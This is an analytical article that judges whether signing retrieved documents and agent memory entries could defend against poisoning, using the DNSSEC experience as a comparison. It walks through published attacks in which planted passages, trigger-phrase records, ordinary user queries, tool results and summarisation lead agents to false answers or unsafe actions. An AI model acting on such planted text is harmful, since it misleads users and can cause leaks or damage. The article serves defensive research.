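# Cryptographic signing of retrieved content and agent memory, judged against the DNSSEC experience

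## Background: retrieval, agent memory, signatures and DNSSEC

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, picks an action such as running a search or sending a message, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished a task. Some of the text comes from retrieval, which fetches documents or passages and places them in the model's input before it answers or acts. Some comes from agent memory, the text that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. An attacker who plants false text in either source can change what the agent does. When the target is the agent's memory, researchers call this memory poisoning. One proposed defence is to attach digital signatures to documents and memory entries, so that software can check who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them since.

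The domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.de into numeric network addresses, faced a similar problem much earlier. The servers that look up names for users keep the answers in a cache, and a forged answer in that cache (cache poisoning) misdirects every user who asks for the name until the entry expires. Engineers responded with DNSSEC, which adds signatures to domain name records. Its core specifications date from 2005, and many operators still do not use it. DNSSEC is probably the closest thing to a long field trial of signing data that machines fetch, store and reuse.

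### How outside text reaches a model

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the agent's cycle as a pair of equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. The function *R* retrieves entries from the memory *M* that seem relevant to *x*. The model *π* then chooses an action *a* based on the input, the retrieved entries and the agent's current goals *g*. The function *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. Neither equation includes a variable for who wrote a memory entry.

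In most systems, the reading step selects passages by similarity. Software converts each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. It converts the query the same way, finds the nearest passages and copies them into the model's input. Designers often add keyword search, or filters on details such as the time of writing. Some rank entries by a weighted mix of relevance, recency and importance, a method that *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey of agent memory, traces to work from 2023. None of these scores measures where a passage came from. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of defences against memory poisoning, points out that ranking by similarity does not check whether a passage can be trusted, so a convincing planted passage can rank as high as a genuine one.

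The writing step matters just as much for signing, because *U* does more than append. Du describes systems that summarise entries, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. Suppose a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The agent first holds three episodic records, which describe particular events. It may later replace them with one semantic record, a general statement that the user prefers the day before the month. No user typed that statement, and a signature on the three original messages would not cover it. Repeated summarising also loses information, so an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive one round and be gone by the third. One bad entry can also affect many later steps, because the agent's decisions determine what it writes, and what it writes shapes later decisions.

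A language model has no reliable way to tell who wrote a passage in its input. It processes the whole input as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), in which special markers separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine can keep commands and data apart, so a well-built query can never run a customer's entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A model that scores CVs for a recruiter may therefore follow an instruction, hidden in a CV, to offer the candidate an interview.

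Experiments suggest that the markers affect models less than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to estimate which role a model assigns to each token. For training, they wrapped identical web text in each kind of marker, so the classifiers could learn only from the markers. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in markers for user text. In that last case, the same passages registered as user text with a probability of only 2%. The model was assigning roles by the style of the text rather than by the markers. The conversation is a case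 study on a single model, but Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, and the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Position in the text matters as well. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) set conflicting instructions against each other in 50 scenarios, once on their own and once inside realistic material that included a long operator prompt, a repository file and a page of saved notes. In the gpt-oss models, the operator's instruction won 76 to 85% of the bare contests and only 46 to 70% of those in realistic text. Whichever instruction came later won more than half the time in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. (The effect on operators was uneven: where their instructions did poorly on their own, the surrounding text sometimes helped.)

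This evidence suggests that a model may give little weight to a note in its input saying that a passage passed a signature check, because the note is only more text. The dependable place for the check is ordinary software that runs before the passage enters the input and can reject it or limit what the agent may do afterwards.

### Hashes, signatures and HMACs

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the data produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of a document's hash can detect any change to the document. An attacker who can replace both the document and the hash defeats this check, but signatures let a reader detect that substitution too.

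A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the data, usually from its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce new ones. In *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026) apply this to agents with a small knowledge base built from several sources. Agent A supplies the rule that all men are mortal and the fact that Socrates is a man, while agent B supplies the rule that all women are mortal and the fact that Hypatia is a woman. Each agent signs the hashes of its own statements, so a reader with A's public key can confirm which statements came from A.

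A hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) is a tag computed from data and a secret key, and checking it requires the same key. Rose, Liu and Gibson's *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026) explains that DNS operators already use HMACs to authenticate messages between their own servers. For agent memory, *SMSR* (2026) proposes a server that computes an HMAC over each entry's content, session identifier and time of writing, and allows only entries with valid tags to be retrieved. This suits a single organisation whose software both writes and reads the store, but not public documents, because anyone able to check a tag could also forge one.

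A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. Tying the key to a named person or organisation takes a further step, and so does judging the content. The signature would still verify if the signed statement were false, if the signer had copied it from an unreliable page, if a thief had used the key, or if acting on the statement would be dangerous.

Signing can also miss a deletion. If each entry is signed separately, a host could leave one out without breaking any signature. Torra and Bras-Amorós write that hashing and signatures make malicious manipulation of a memory impossible, even when a third party hosts it. This is right for altered or invented entries, as long as the keys are safe. They also point to provenance structures, protected records of who changed what, as a way to establish completeness. The designers of DNSSEC met the same problem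 and created a separate record type for it.

### Looking up a domain name

Domain names form a tree. The root is at the top, top-level domains such as .de are below it, and names such as example.de are below .de. A zone is a portion of this tree under one administration. In a delegation, the operator of a zone hands a branch to somebody else, and the parent zone holds records that point to the name servers of the child zone.

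A phone or laptop seldom walks the tree itself. It sends its query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and is often run by their internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer for example.de, it asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for .de. A .de server refers it to the servers for example.de, and one of those returns the address. The resolver passes the address on and keeps a copy until the record's time-to-live (TTL) expires. Until then, everyone who asks that resolver for example.de gets the stored copy. Since a lookup comes before nearly every connection on the internet, one forged entry can affect many people. The original protocol gave the resolver no cryptographic way to check where the data came from.

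### A signed lookup of example.de

DNSSEC adds four types of record. An RRSIG record holds a signature over a set of records that share a name and a type. A DNSKEY record holds one of a zone's public keys. A DS (delegation signer) record sits in the parent zone and holds a hash of a child zone's key. An NSEC record lists what exists in a zone, and so shows what does not. In *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (2005), Arends, Austein and colleagues stress that the signing key belongs to the zone, not to the servers that hand out its data. An answer can therefore pass through any number of servers and still be checked. Drawing on Cloudflare's experience of running a large public resolver, Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley similarly note in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that signatures travel with the records, so a resolver can verify a cached record as well as a fresh one.

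Zones typically have two kinds of key. The zone signing key signs the ordinary records. The key signing key signs the zone's set of DNSKEY records, and the parent publishes its hash. This division lets an operator replace the zone signing key without involving the parent, and keep the private half of the key signing key offline. Resolvers do not distinguish between the two kinds of key when they validate (check) signatures, and a small zone can use a single key for both jobs.

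Suppose the holder of example.de has signed the zone, and a resolver with an empty cache looks up the domain's address. *DNSSEC Protocol Modifications* (Arends, 2005) sets out the following checks, given here in logical order.

1. The resolver starts from a trust anchor, a public key that it accepts in advance. Normally this is the key signing key of the root, which reaches the resolver by some route outside the DNS, often with the software itself. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, from the body that publishes the root's keys, the root has signed with a key named KSK-2024 since 11 October 2026. The resolver fetches the root's DNSKEY records, confirms that the trusted key is among them, and checks that this key signed the whole set. If so, every key in the set counts as authentic, including the root's zone signing key.
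2. The resolver fetches the DS record for .de from the root zone and checks its RRSIG with the root's zone signing key.
3. It fetches the DNSKEY records of .de and hashes the key that the DS record identifies. If the hash matches, and if that key signed the .de key set, then all the keys of .de are authentic.
4. It fetches the DS record for example.de from the .de zone and checks its signature with the zone signing key of .de.
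5. It fetches the DNSKEY records of example.de and repeats the comparison of hashes and the check on the key set.
6. It fetches the address record with its RRSIG and checks that signature with the zone signing key of example.de.

A resolver in regular use skips most of this, since it already has the keys for the root and .de in its cache.

For each signature, the resolver checks that the current time falls between the start and expiry dates, that the signature identifies a key it has already authenticated, and that the signer named in the RRSIG is the zone that contains the record. The last check prevents the holder of another .de name, even one with valid keys, from signing an address for example.de. The resolver then puts the records into a standard form, because details such as the remaining TTL change along the way, and verifies the signature mathematically. If the answer passes, the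 resolver may keep it no longer than the signature remains valid.

### Secure, insecure and bogus

Validation normally ends in one of three results.

- **Secure.** The resolver has an unbroken chain from its trust anchor to the answer, and every signature is valid. It returns the answer and can set a flag in the reply, the AD bit, to mark the data as authenticated.
- **Insecure.** The resolver has signed proof that the chain stops at some delegation. It returns the answer without the flag, and the user gets what DNS offered before DNSSEC, with no protection against forgery.
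- **Bogus.** The chain shows that the data ought to carry valid signatures, but the check fails: a signature is missing, expired or wrong. The resolver withholds the answer and returns a general error, SERVFAIL, unless the client has explicitly asked for unchecked data.

The specifications also name a fourth state, indeterminate, but define it somewhat differently. RFC 4033 applies it where no trust anchor covers the relevant part of the DNS tree, and RFC 4035 applies it where the resolver cannot obtain the records it needs to decide whether the data should be signed.

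"Bogus" covers both attacks and accidents. A forged record fails the check, and so does a genuine record whose operator forgot to renew the signature. In both cases the site does not load. Arends and colleagues warned in 2005 that switching on validation could make entire legitimate zones unreachable because of configuration errors or bugs. An unsigned zone carries no such risk, which makes it harder to persuade its owner to sign.

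The protection usually stops at the resolver. Most user devices leave signature checking to the resolver, according to *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. Somebody who can tamper with the connection between device and resolver can still replace the answer, or set the AD bit on a false one. Arends therefore forbids devices to rely on the resolver's checking unless they trust the resolver and reach it over a secure channel.

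### Proving that a zone is unsigned

A resolver can reach an insecure result only if the parent zone provides evidence, signed with its own key, that the zone is unsigned. If missing signatures were enough, an attacker could strip the signatures from a reply, insert a false address and have the resolver treat the zone as one that had never adopted DNSSEC.

Arends describes a signed zone named "example" with two children. One child, a.example, has signed its records, so the parent holds a signed DS record for it. The other, b.example, has not. For b.example, the parent holds a signed NSEC record that lists every record type the parent has at that name. The list is NS (the pointer to the child's servers), RRSIG and NSEC, with no DS. A resolver that verifies this NSEC record has proof that no chain of trust leads to b.example, and only then may it accept unsigned answers from there. If a referral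 arrives with neither a DS record nor proof of its absence, the resolver must query the parent's servers. This stops an attacker from making a signed child look unsigned by deleting its DS record from a reply, because forging the proof of absence requires the parent's private key.

The same NSEC record also gives the next name in the zone's alphabetical order, ns1.example. Because the record is signed, it proves that no name exists between its own name and ns1.example, so a resolver can reject a forged claim that ml.example exists. NSEC records also reduce privacy somewhat, since anyone can follow them from name to name and list the entire zone. A variant, NSEC3, uses hashes of the names instead.

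The one deliberate exception to this strictness is that a resolver treats a child zone as unsigned if the zone is signed only with algorithms the resolver does not support.

### The cache and the memory store

A DNS resolver's cache and an agent's memory both store answers from outside sources and reuse them later, usually without going back to the source. Torra and Bras-Amorós built a reasoning program that looks for a fact in its local cache, queries an external knowledge base only if the fact isn't there, and saves the answer for next time. A resolver handles addresses in nearly the same way. If agent memory is similar enough to a resolver's cache, three decades of work on DNSSEC should help predict what signed memory can protect and where it will cause trouble.

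There are reasons to doubt that the DNSSEC experience carries over to retrieved content and agent memory. A resolver stores a record with its signature and passes on the same data, while an agent rewrites what it stores. The DNS hierarchy gives each domain exactly one zone with the authority to sign for it, but no one has that authority over a medical claim or a software tip. In DNSSEC, a parent zone can also prove that a child zone is unsigned. Web pages have no equivalent, so an agent that finds an unsigned page cannot tell whether the author never signed it or an attacker removed the signature. Finally, knowing who published a DNS record nearly settles whether it is correct, since the right address for example.de is whatever address its holder publishes, but a statement in a document can be false even if its author really wrote it.

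*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a case that challenges the comparison with DNSSEC. A help desk agent investigates a failed login for a user named Bob and reads a log entry from an outside address claiming that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent grants Bob administrator rights and records them in its memory. In a later session, the agent reads the note and trusts Bob's requests more. If the system signed its memory entries, the note would have a valid signature, because the agent wrote it.

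## Recorded attacks on DNS caches, document stores and agent memory

Unlike the false note about Bob, which the agent wrote itself, a forged address in a DNS cache usually comes from somebody with no authority over the domain, so validation can reject it. For judging what signatures can do, the identity of the writer matters more than the technique, and the false text in the recorded attacks comes from one of three writers:

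- an outsider, who has no right to write to the store or to sign for the source;
- an authorised writer, such as a user or contributor whose entries the system accepts;
- the agent itself, when it saves or summarises material from an untrusted page, email or tool.

Cache poisoning is mostly the work of outsiders. Many attacks on agent memory go through an authorised writer or the agent.

### Forged answers in DNS caches

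Early resolver software kept almost any record that arrived in a reply, even one unrelated to the question. In July 1997 Eugene Kashpureff, who ran an alternative domain registry called AlterNIC, exploited this to redirect visitors from the website of InterNIC, the official registry, to AlterNIC's site. Developers then made resolvers stricter about unrelated records, so attackers had to guess the values a resolver checks before accepting a reply.

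Each DNS query carries a 16-bit transaction ID that the reply must repeat. An attacker who can forge source addresses can try to answer before the real server does, but the forged reply must have the right ID. Guessing a well-chosen random ID takes 32,768 attempts on average, according to CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). The same advisory lists several older weaknesses that made guessing easier. Some resolvers sent several identical queries at once, so a forged reply could match any of their IDs. In 2007 the researcher Amit Klein examined products that chose predictable IDs, including Microsoft's DNS server and BIND, a widely used server program from the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC). Many resolvers also sent every query from the same network port, so the attacker didn't have to guess the port for each query.

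Caching gave some protection because, after a failed attempt, the resolver kept the genuine answer and the attacker had to wait for its TTL to expire before trying again. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to retry without waiting. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, warned that existing tools could reliably poison a domain of the attacker's choice on most resolver software then in use.

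Vendors prepared their response in secret. They first met jointly at Microsoft's offices on 31 March 2008, and almost all DNS vendors released patches on 8 July, according to a timeline from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers. Kaminsky was to keep the details private until August. On 21 July a blogger published a largely correct guess, and a post from the security company Matasano confirmed it. Operators had less than two weeks to install the patches before the method became public.

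The patches made resolvers send each query from a randomly chosen port, so an attacker had to guess the port as well as the ID. This added roughly 16 bits to the guess. If every port were available, the average number of attempts would rise from 32,768 to about 2.1 billion. The real gain is smaller because software cannot use all ports, and some home and office routers rewrite the ports in a predictable order. CERT/CC judged that the change cut an attacker's chances by several orders of magnitude, but that ruling out poisoning would require a protocol change such as DNSSEC. Some programs already chose random ports. The slides in Clegg (2008), *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, list djbdns, PowerDNS and Unbound as not vulnerable, and BIND, Cisco, Juniper and Microsoft as vulnerable.

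ISC's *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), the advisory that accompanied its BIND patch, called DNSSEC "the only definitive solution" but conceded that nobody could expect its immediate deployment. A resolver operator could randomise ports without anyone else's cooperation by installing an update, but DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner has signed the zone and the resolver's operator has turned on validation.

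Port randomisation worked for about twelve years. In 2020 researchers at the University of California, Riverside and Tsinghua University described SAD DNS, an attack that found a query's port through a side effect of how operating systems limit their error messages. The attacker then had to guess only the 16-bit ID. Operating system developers changed the limits to hide this side effect. In October 2025 BIND's makers disclosed two more flaws. One was a weak random number generator that could make both ports and IDs predictable. The other let BIND cache records it had not asked for, much as resolvers had in 1997. Unbound's makers disclosed a related flaw the same month.

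Validation would have kept all of these attacks from delivering a false address for a signed zone, because none of them gives the attacker the zone's private key. An attacker could still cause an outage. A parent zone does not sign the NS records that point to a child zone's servers, so a forged NS record can enter even a validating resolver's cache. Answers from the false servers then fail validation, and the domain stops working for that resolver's users.

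Researchers know much less about how often attackers poison caches in practice. ISC knew of no active exploits when it published its advisory in July 2008. By the end of the month, attackers had poisoned an AT&T cache serving the Austin, Texas, area and sent people who asked for Google to a page of advertisements. A forged record disappears when its TTL expires and leaves little evidence, so the small number of confirmed cases does not show that poisoning is rare.

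False addresses can also come from authorised accounts. Someone who steals a domain owner's account password can change the genuine record, and if the DNS provider signs the zone automatically, the false address gets a valid signature. The cache correctly stores what the zone publishes, so this is not strictly cache poisoning. The equivalent problem is much more common in agent memory.

### Planted documents

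An attacker has to impersonate a server to mislead a DNS resolver, but can often get text into a document store without impersonating anyone, because these stores collect text from places where anyone may publish.

The best-known demonstration is now history. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, chose questions and a false answer for each, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. Their attacker could add five texts per question to the store but could not read the store or query the language model. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker also had no access to the retriever, the component that selects passages. On a set of real search questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the store held 2,681,468 clean texts. (The tests covered eight language models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which newer models have since replaced.)

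The size of the store gave little protection, because a text written for one question will usually be closer to that question than nearly all of the other 2.7 million texts. The planted text must then lead the model to the false answer. The model receives only a handful of passages, so five planted ones can crowd out the rest. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to a single text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks.

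Whether a signature would help depends on how the text got in. Zou and colleagues mention three routes: editing Wikipedia, publishing a fake news site, and adding files to a company's store as an insider. All three involve an authorised writer. Wikipedia accepts edits from the public, so if it signed its pages, it would also sign a false sentence until another editor removed it. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, presented as conservative, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The owner of a fake news site could sign every article with the site's own key. A signature scheme would, however, detect a passage inserted under Wikipedia's name by someone who broke into the store.

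In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker with more access, who can add a few records to an agent's memory or document store and knows the inner workings of the embedding model. The planted records are retrieved only when a user's request contains a trigger phrase, so the attacker also needs a way to get that phrase into the request. Chen and colleagues added 20 records to a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 to a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages and 2 to a health records agent's 700 experiences. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and versions of LLaMA 3. On average, 81.2% of triggered requests retrieved only planted records, and 62.6% ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only 0.74%, which makes such an attack hard to notice.

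The 62.6% figure should be treated with some caution. For the health records agent on LLaMA 3, with one type of retriever, the agent chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, yet Chen and colleagues count the final harm in 68.9% of all cases. The agent got only about a third of ordinary requests right, so some of those outcomes may have been plain mistakes. Later papers have also confused two of the results. *SMSR* reports 62% end-to-end success for a single planted record, but in the original experiment 62.0% is how often a single record led to successful retrieval.

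The attacker in *AgentPoison* could be an outsider or an authorised writer. Chen and colleagues mention malicious Wikipedia edits and a memory hosted by another company, where an intruder might write records directly. *SMSR* adds other examples of direct access, such as a badly configured database or a stolen backup to which the thief can add entries. The direct-access cases most resemble DNS cache poisoning, because the attacker can write to the storage but does not hold the signing key. Signing memory is also most clearly useful in these cases.

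### Poison from authorised users

An attacker may not need access to the storage. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to what any customer can do, which is send requests and read the answers. The agent saves records of its past work and consults them when it gets a similar request. The attacker uses a series of requests to make the agent save records with faulty reasoning, such as a claim that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. When somebody later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records and may return the second patient's prescriptions.

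Dong and colleagues call the attack MINJA and tested it on a shopping agent, a health records agent and a question-answering agent, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Across all settings, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the desired record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

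These results depend on a shared memory, in which one user's records can influence another user's answers. Separate memories would block the simple form of the attack, though Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over the victim's account. The memories were also small. The health records agent began with four records and the other two with none, and other users' requests added only 30 to 50 more during the main tests. When the researchers raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other, and it barely changed for the shopping agent.

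Signatures would do little to help identify these records as malicious, because the attacker has a legitimate account and the agent stores each record through its normal process. Inspecting the requests did not work reliably either. A detector that Dong and colleagues wrote for the hospital attack caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on one hospital data set but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A general-purpose detector caught more kinds of attack but flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the same hospital data set.

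Companies already try something similar on the public. Microsoft (2026) searched links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Most were in links behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some had used ready-made tools that were marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

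These writes are technically authorised, because the request comes from the user's own account, even though a marketing department wrote it. A signature tied to that account would be valid. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many changed an assistant's memory or its later advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count is good evidence that ordinary businesses find the technique attractive, but it is little help in judging the harm so far.

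### Poison that the agent writes itself

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack on agents that learn by saving examples of successful work. Without talking to the agent, the attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project documentation, and the agent reads it and runs the code inside. The code adds invented successes to the agent's memory, some of which recommend unsafe shortcuts such as skipping a data check. Srivastava and He tested a data analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open-source framework, running on GPT-4o. Ten of the 110 records in its memory were poisoned, and these accounted for 23 of the 48 records (47.9%) the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary requests.

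This share is high given that the poisoned records made up only 9% of the store, but the experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent then adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they do not report how often. They also wrote the 12 requests themselves, and the attacker's document supplied both the 100 harmless records and the poisoned ones. An agent with a long history of its own might retrieve the planted records less often.

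As a remedy, they propose that the agent sign a record only after finishing a task and confirming the result. This should expose records that the document's code wrote straight to disk, if the code could not reach the signing key. It would help less against a document that persuaded the agent to save a bad lesson through its normal procedure.

The newest large test, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), covers that procedure. It ran agents through 155 series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. The attacker controls only part of one result from an outside tool, such as an email or a document. When the session ends, the memory system processes what happened and decides what to keep. The test compared five such systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model.

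With a simple planted instruction and tasks from a single field, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 14.5% of runs with the memory system Mem0 and 45.7% with A-MEM. The other three memory systems fell in between. Across the five systems, the attack affected 7.8% to 21.0% of individual tasks. When Yang and colleagues used another model to refine the instruction for each memory system, the attack affected more runs, between 30.1% and 71.0%. The problem persists with newer models.

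The systems differed mainly in how they handled the instruction after the agent had read it. Four of them stored it in some form in about 98% of runs. Mem0 did so in only 60.8%, possibly because it extracts short facts and drops the rest. Graphiti, which stores a network of relations, kept the instruction almost every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, its store contained the full text, but the facts it retrieved omitted the instruction.

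Yang and colleagues also tracked copies of planted instructions, which can arise when an agent acts on an instruction it has retrieved and saves a record of doing so. In the runs with simple instructions, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one such copy, depending on the memory system. Revoking the original entry would leave these copies in place, each with a valid signature from the agent, unless the system had recorded which entry each one came from.

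Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, describe a possible attack on OpenClaw, an agent that runs permanently on its owner's computer. A stranger's email recommends a daily health check for the machine and includes a web address. The agent summarises the email into a memory note. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts that web address every day. Signatures on the order and the note would both be valid, because the owner gave the order and the agent wrote the note. Maloyan and Namiot traced the path through OpenClaw's source code but did not measure how often a model would carry out these steps. They note that OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted when it enters the model's input, but no later step checks that mark.

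*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how an attacker could spread harmless-looking pieces of an instruction over several untrusted sources and wait for the agent to combine them in a summary. The complete, harmful instruction then exists only in text that the agent wrote and signed. Ouyang and Hou also point out that a signature can prove that a result came from a particular tool, but the tool may have built the result from text that an attacker supplied. Torra and Bras-Amorós see interactions between agents as a harder risk than direct tampering with memory.

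### What the success rates count

The published percentages look comparable but count different events.

| Study | Who writes the false text | Access the attacker needs | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Authorised contributor, or an outsider who breaks in | Can add five texts per question | False answers to the chosen questions: 97% on one data set |
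| Chen and colleagues, 2024 (history) | Outsider or authorised contributor | Can add records, knows the embedding model, can get a trigger into requests | Triggered requests that end in the intended harm: 62.6% |
| Dong and colleagues, 2025 | Authorised user, through the agent | Ordinary requests to an agent with shared memory | Requests about the victim that produce the attacker's reasoning: 76.8% |
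| Srivastava and He, 2025 | Agent, after running code in a document | One document that the agent reads | Poisoned share of retrieved records: 47.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Agent, after reading a tool's result | Part of one tool result | Runs with at least one affected later task: 14.5% to 45.7% |

The results also seem to conflict on whether a fuller store is safer. Five planted texts succeeded among 2.7 million in *PoisonedRAG*, but 100 harmless requests more than halved MINJA's success on one set of hospital records. This is probably because planted records compete only with similar ones. Requests about different patients tend to be short and worded alike, so harmless records easily displace the planted ones, whereas few of the millions of texts in the *PoisonedRAG* store resembled any one target question. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they filled each memory with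 about 50 earlier conversations. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system and none in Letta, but with Memora it still changed at least one later task in 45.2% of runs.

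## How signed documents and signed memory entries work

Signed documents and signed memory entries use the same mathematics but are signed at different moments. A publisher signs a document before any agent sees it, whereas an agent's own system signs a memory entry after the agent has read someone else's text and often reworded it. The publisher's signature can show where a text came from, but it tends to become useless when a retrieval system splits the document. The signature on a memory entry survives retrieval easily, but on its own it identifies only the last writer.

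### A content credential, step by step

The best-known format for signed documents comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body. Its content credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, normally stored inside the file. Suppose a health agency uses software that supports the format to publish a PDF leaflet on the dose of a medicine. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (2026) sets out these steps.

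1. **Assertions.** The publishing software writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. They can describe its origin, the edits to it or the tools involved. The software lists separately the "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own, and the "gathered" ones, such as details that a person typed in, which do not.
2. **Binding.** One assertion, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file's bytes. The credential sits inside the same file, so the hash cannot cover all of it: the software would need the finished credential to compute a hash that belongs in the credential. It therefore records which bytes to leave out and hashes the rest.
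3. **Claim.** The software lists the assertions, each with its own hash, in a single record called the claim. If anyone later changes an assertion, its hash will no longer match the one in the claim.
4. **Signature.** The software signs the claim with its private key. It should also ask an outside authority for a signed time-stamp. Without one, the credential stops being valid as soon as the signer's certificate expires.
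5. **Certificate.** The software attaches a certificate, in which an issuing authority states who holds the matching public key, along with any intermediate certificates.
6. **Trust list.** The reader's verifier follows the certificates upward until it reaches an authority on its trust list. C2PA maintains a list of its own, and the operator of a verifier can add others. A user can also keep a private "address book" of individual signers.

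The verifier reports on the credential and the file separately. The file passes if its hash still matches. A credential is well-formed if it follows the format's rules. It is valid if the signature also verifies and the certificate was in force and not revoked. It is trusted only if the certificate also chains to the trust list. Anybody can produce a valid credential with a certificate they made themselves, so an agent that checks only for validity learns very little.

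C2PA differs from DNSSEC in two ways that matter for agents. First, a C2PA verifier starts from many trusted certificates instead of a single root key, and no rule limits which signers may vouch for medical content. Second, the signer is usually a product. Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, C2PA's own trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software instead of people and organisations. A trusted credential on the leaflet would therefore show that a recognised publishing program produced it. To confirm that the health agency stands behind the leaflet, a verifier needs either a format extension that records identity or an agency certificate that the verifier's operator has chosen to trust.

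C2PA acknowledges in a plain-language explainer that a credential cannot show that content is true and that anyone can remove one from a file. It also advises readers not to distrust a file merely because it lacks a credential. This is fair to publishers who never adopted the format, but it means that a file stripped of its credential loses only a mark of quality, while stripping a DNSSEC signature makes the answer bogus. C2PA's partial remedy is a "soft binding", a watermark or fingerprint of the content that software can use to look up a lost credential in a repository. Soft bindings are designed to match altered copies, so the specification forbids using them as proof that a file is unchanged.

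*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Agents that give medical advice or move money seem similarly high-stakes.

### Text and web pages

Most of the formats that C2PA supports are for images, audio and video, while agents mostly read text. PDFs and common office and e-book formats can hold a credential because they have room for extra data. A plain text file has no such room, and C2PA added a method for it only in version 2.3. Software converts the credential into a run of invisible Unicode characters and places them in the text. A C2PA announcement lists plain text among the version's new file types, but C2PA's implementation guidance for the same version still gives text and XML as examples of formats that cannot hold a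 credential, and suggests keeping the credential in a separate repository.

Web pages came later still. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 defines three methods for text:

- A plain text file has the invisible characters at the end.
- Source code, configuration files and similar structured text can have a visible block inside a comment or at the top of the file, which contains the credential or its web address.
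- An HTML page can include the credential in its header or link to a copy elsewhere.

Encypher sells signing services and helped write the text specification, so it has an interest in the format's success, but its free library shows that all three methods have working code. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, so a pasted text can keep its credential after somebody edits the words around it. The hash then no longer matches, and the verifier should reject the text.

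### What retrieval does to the signature

Suppose the leaflet has a trusted credential and an agent's document store collects it. The store's software extracts the text from the PDF, removes page numbers and headers, rejoins words split by line breaks, and divides the result into passages of perhaps 300 words. When a user asks about the dose, the software places one of those passages in the model's input. The hash in the credential covers the bytes of the original PDF, so it matches neither the passage nor the full extracted text. The publisher's signature is still valid, but the software no longer has the data it covers.

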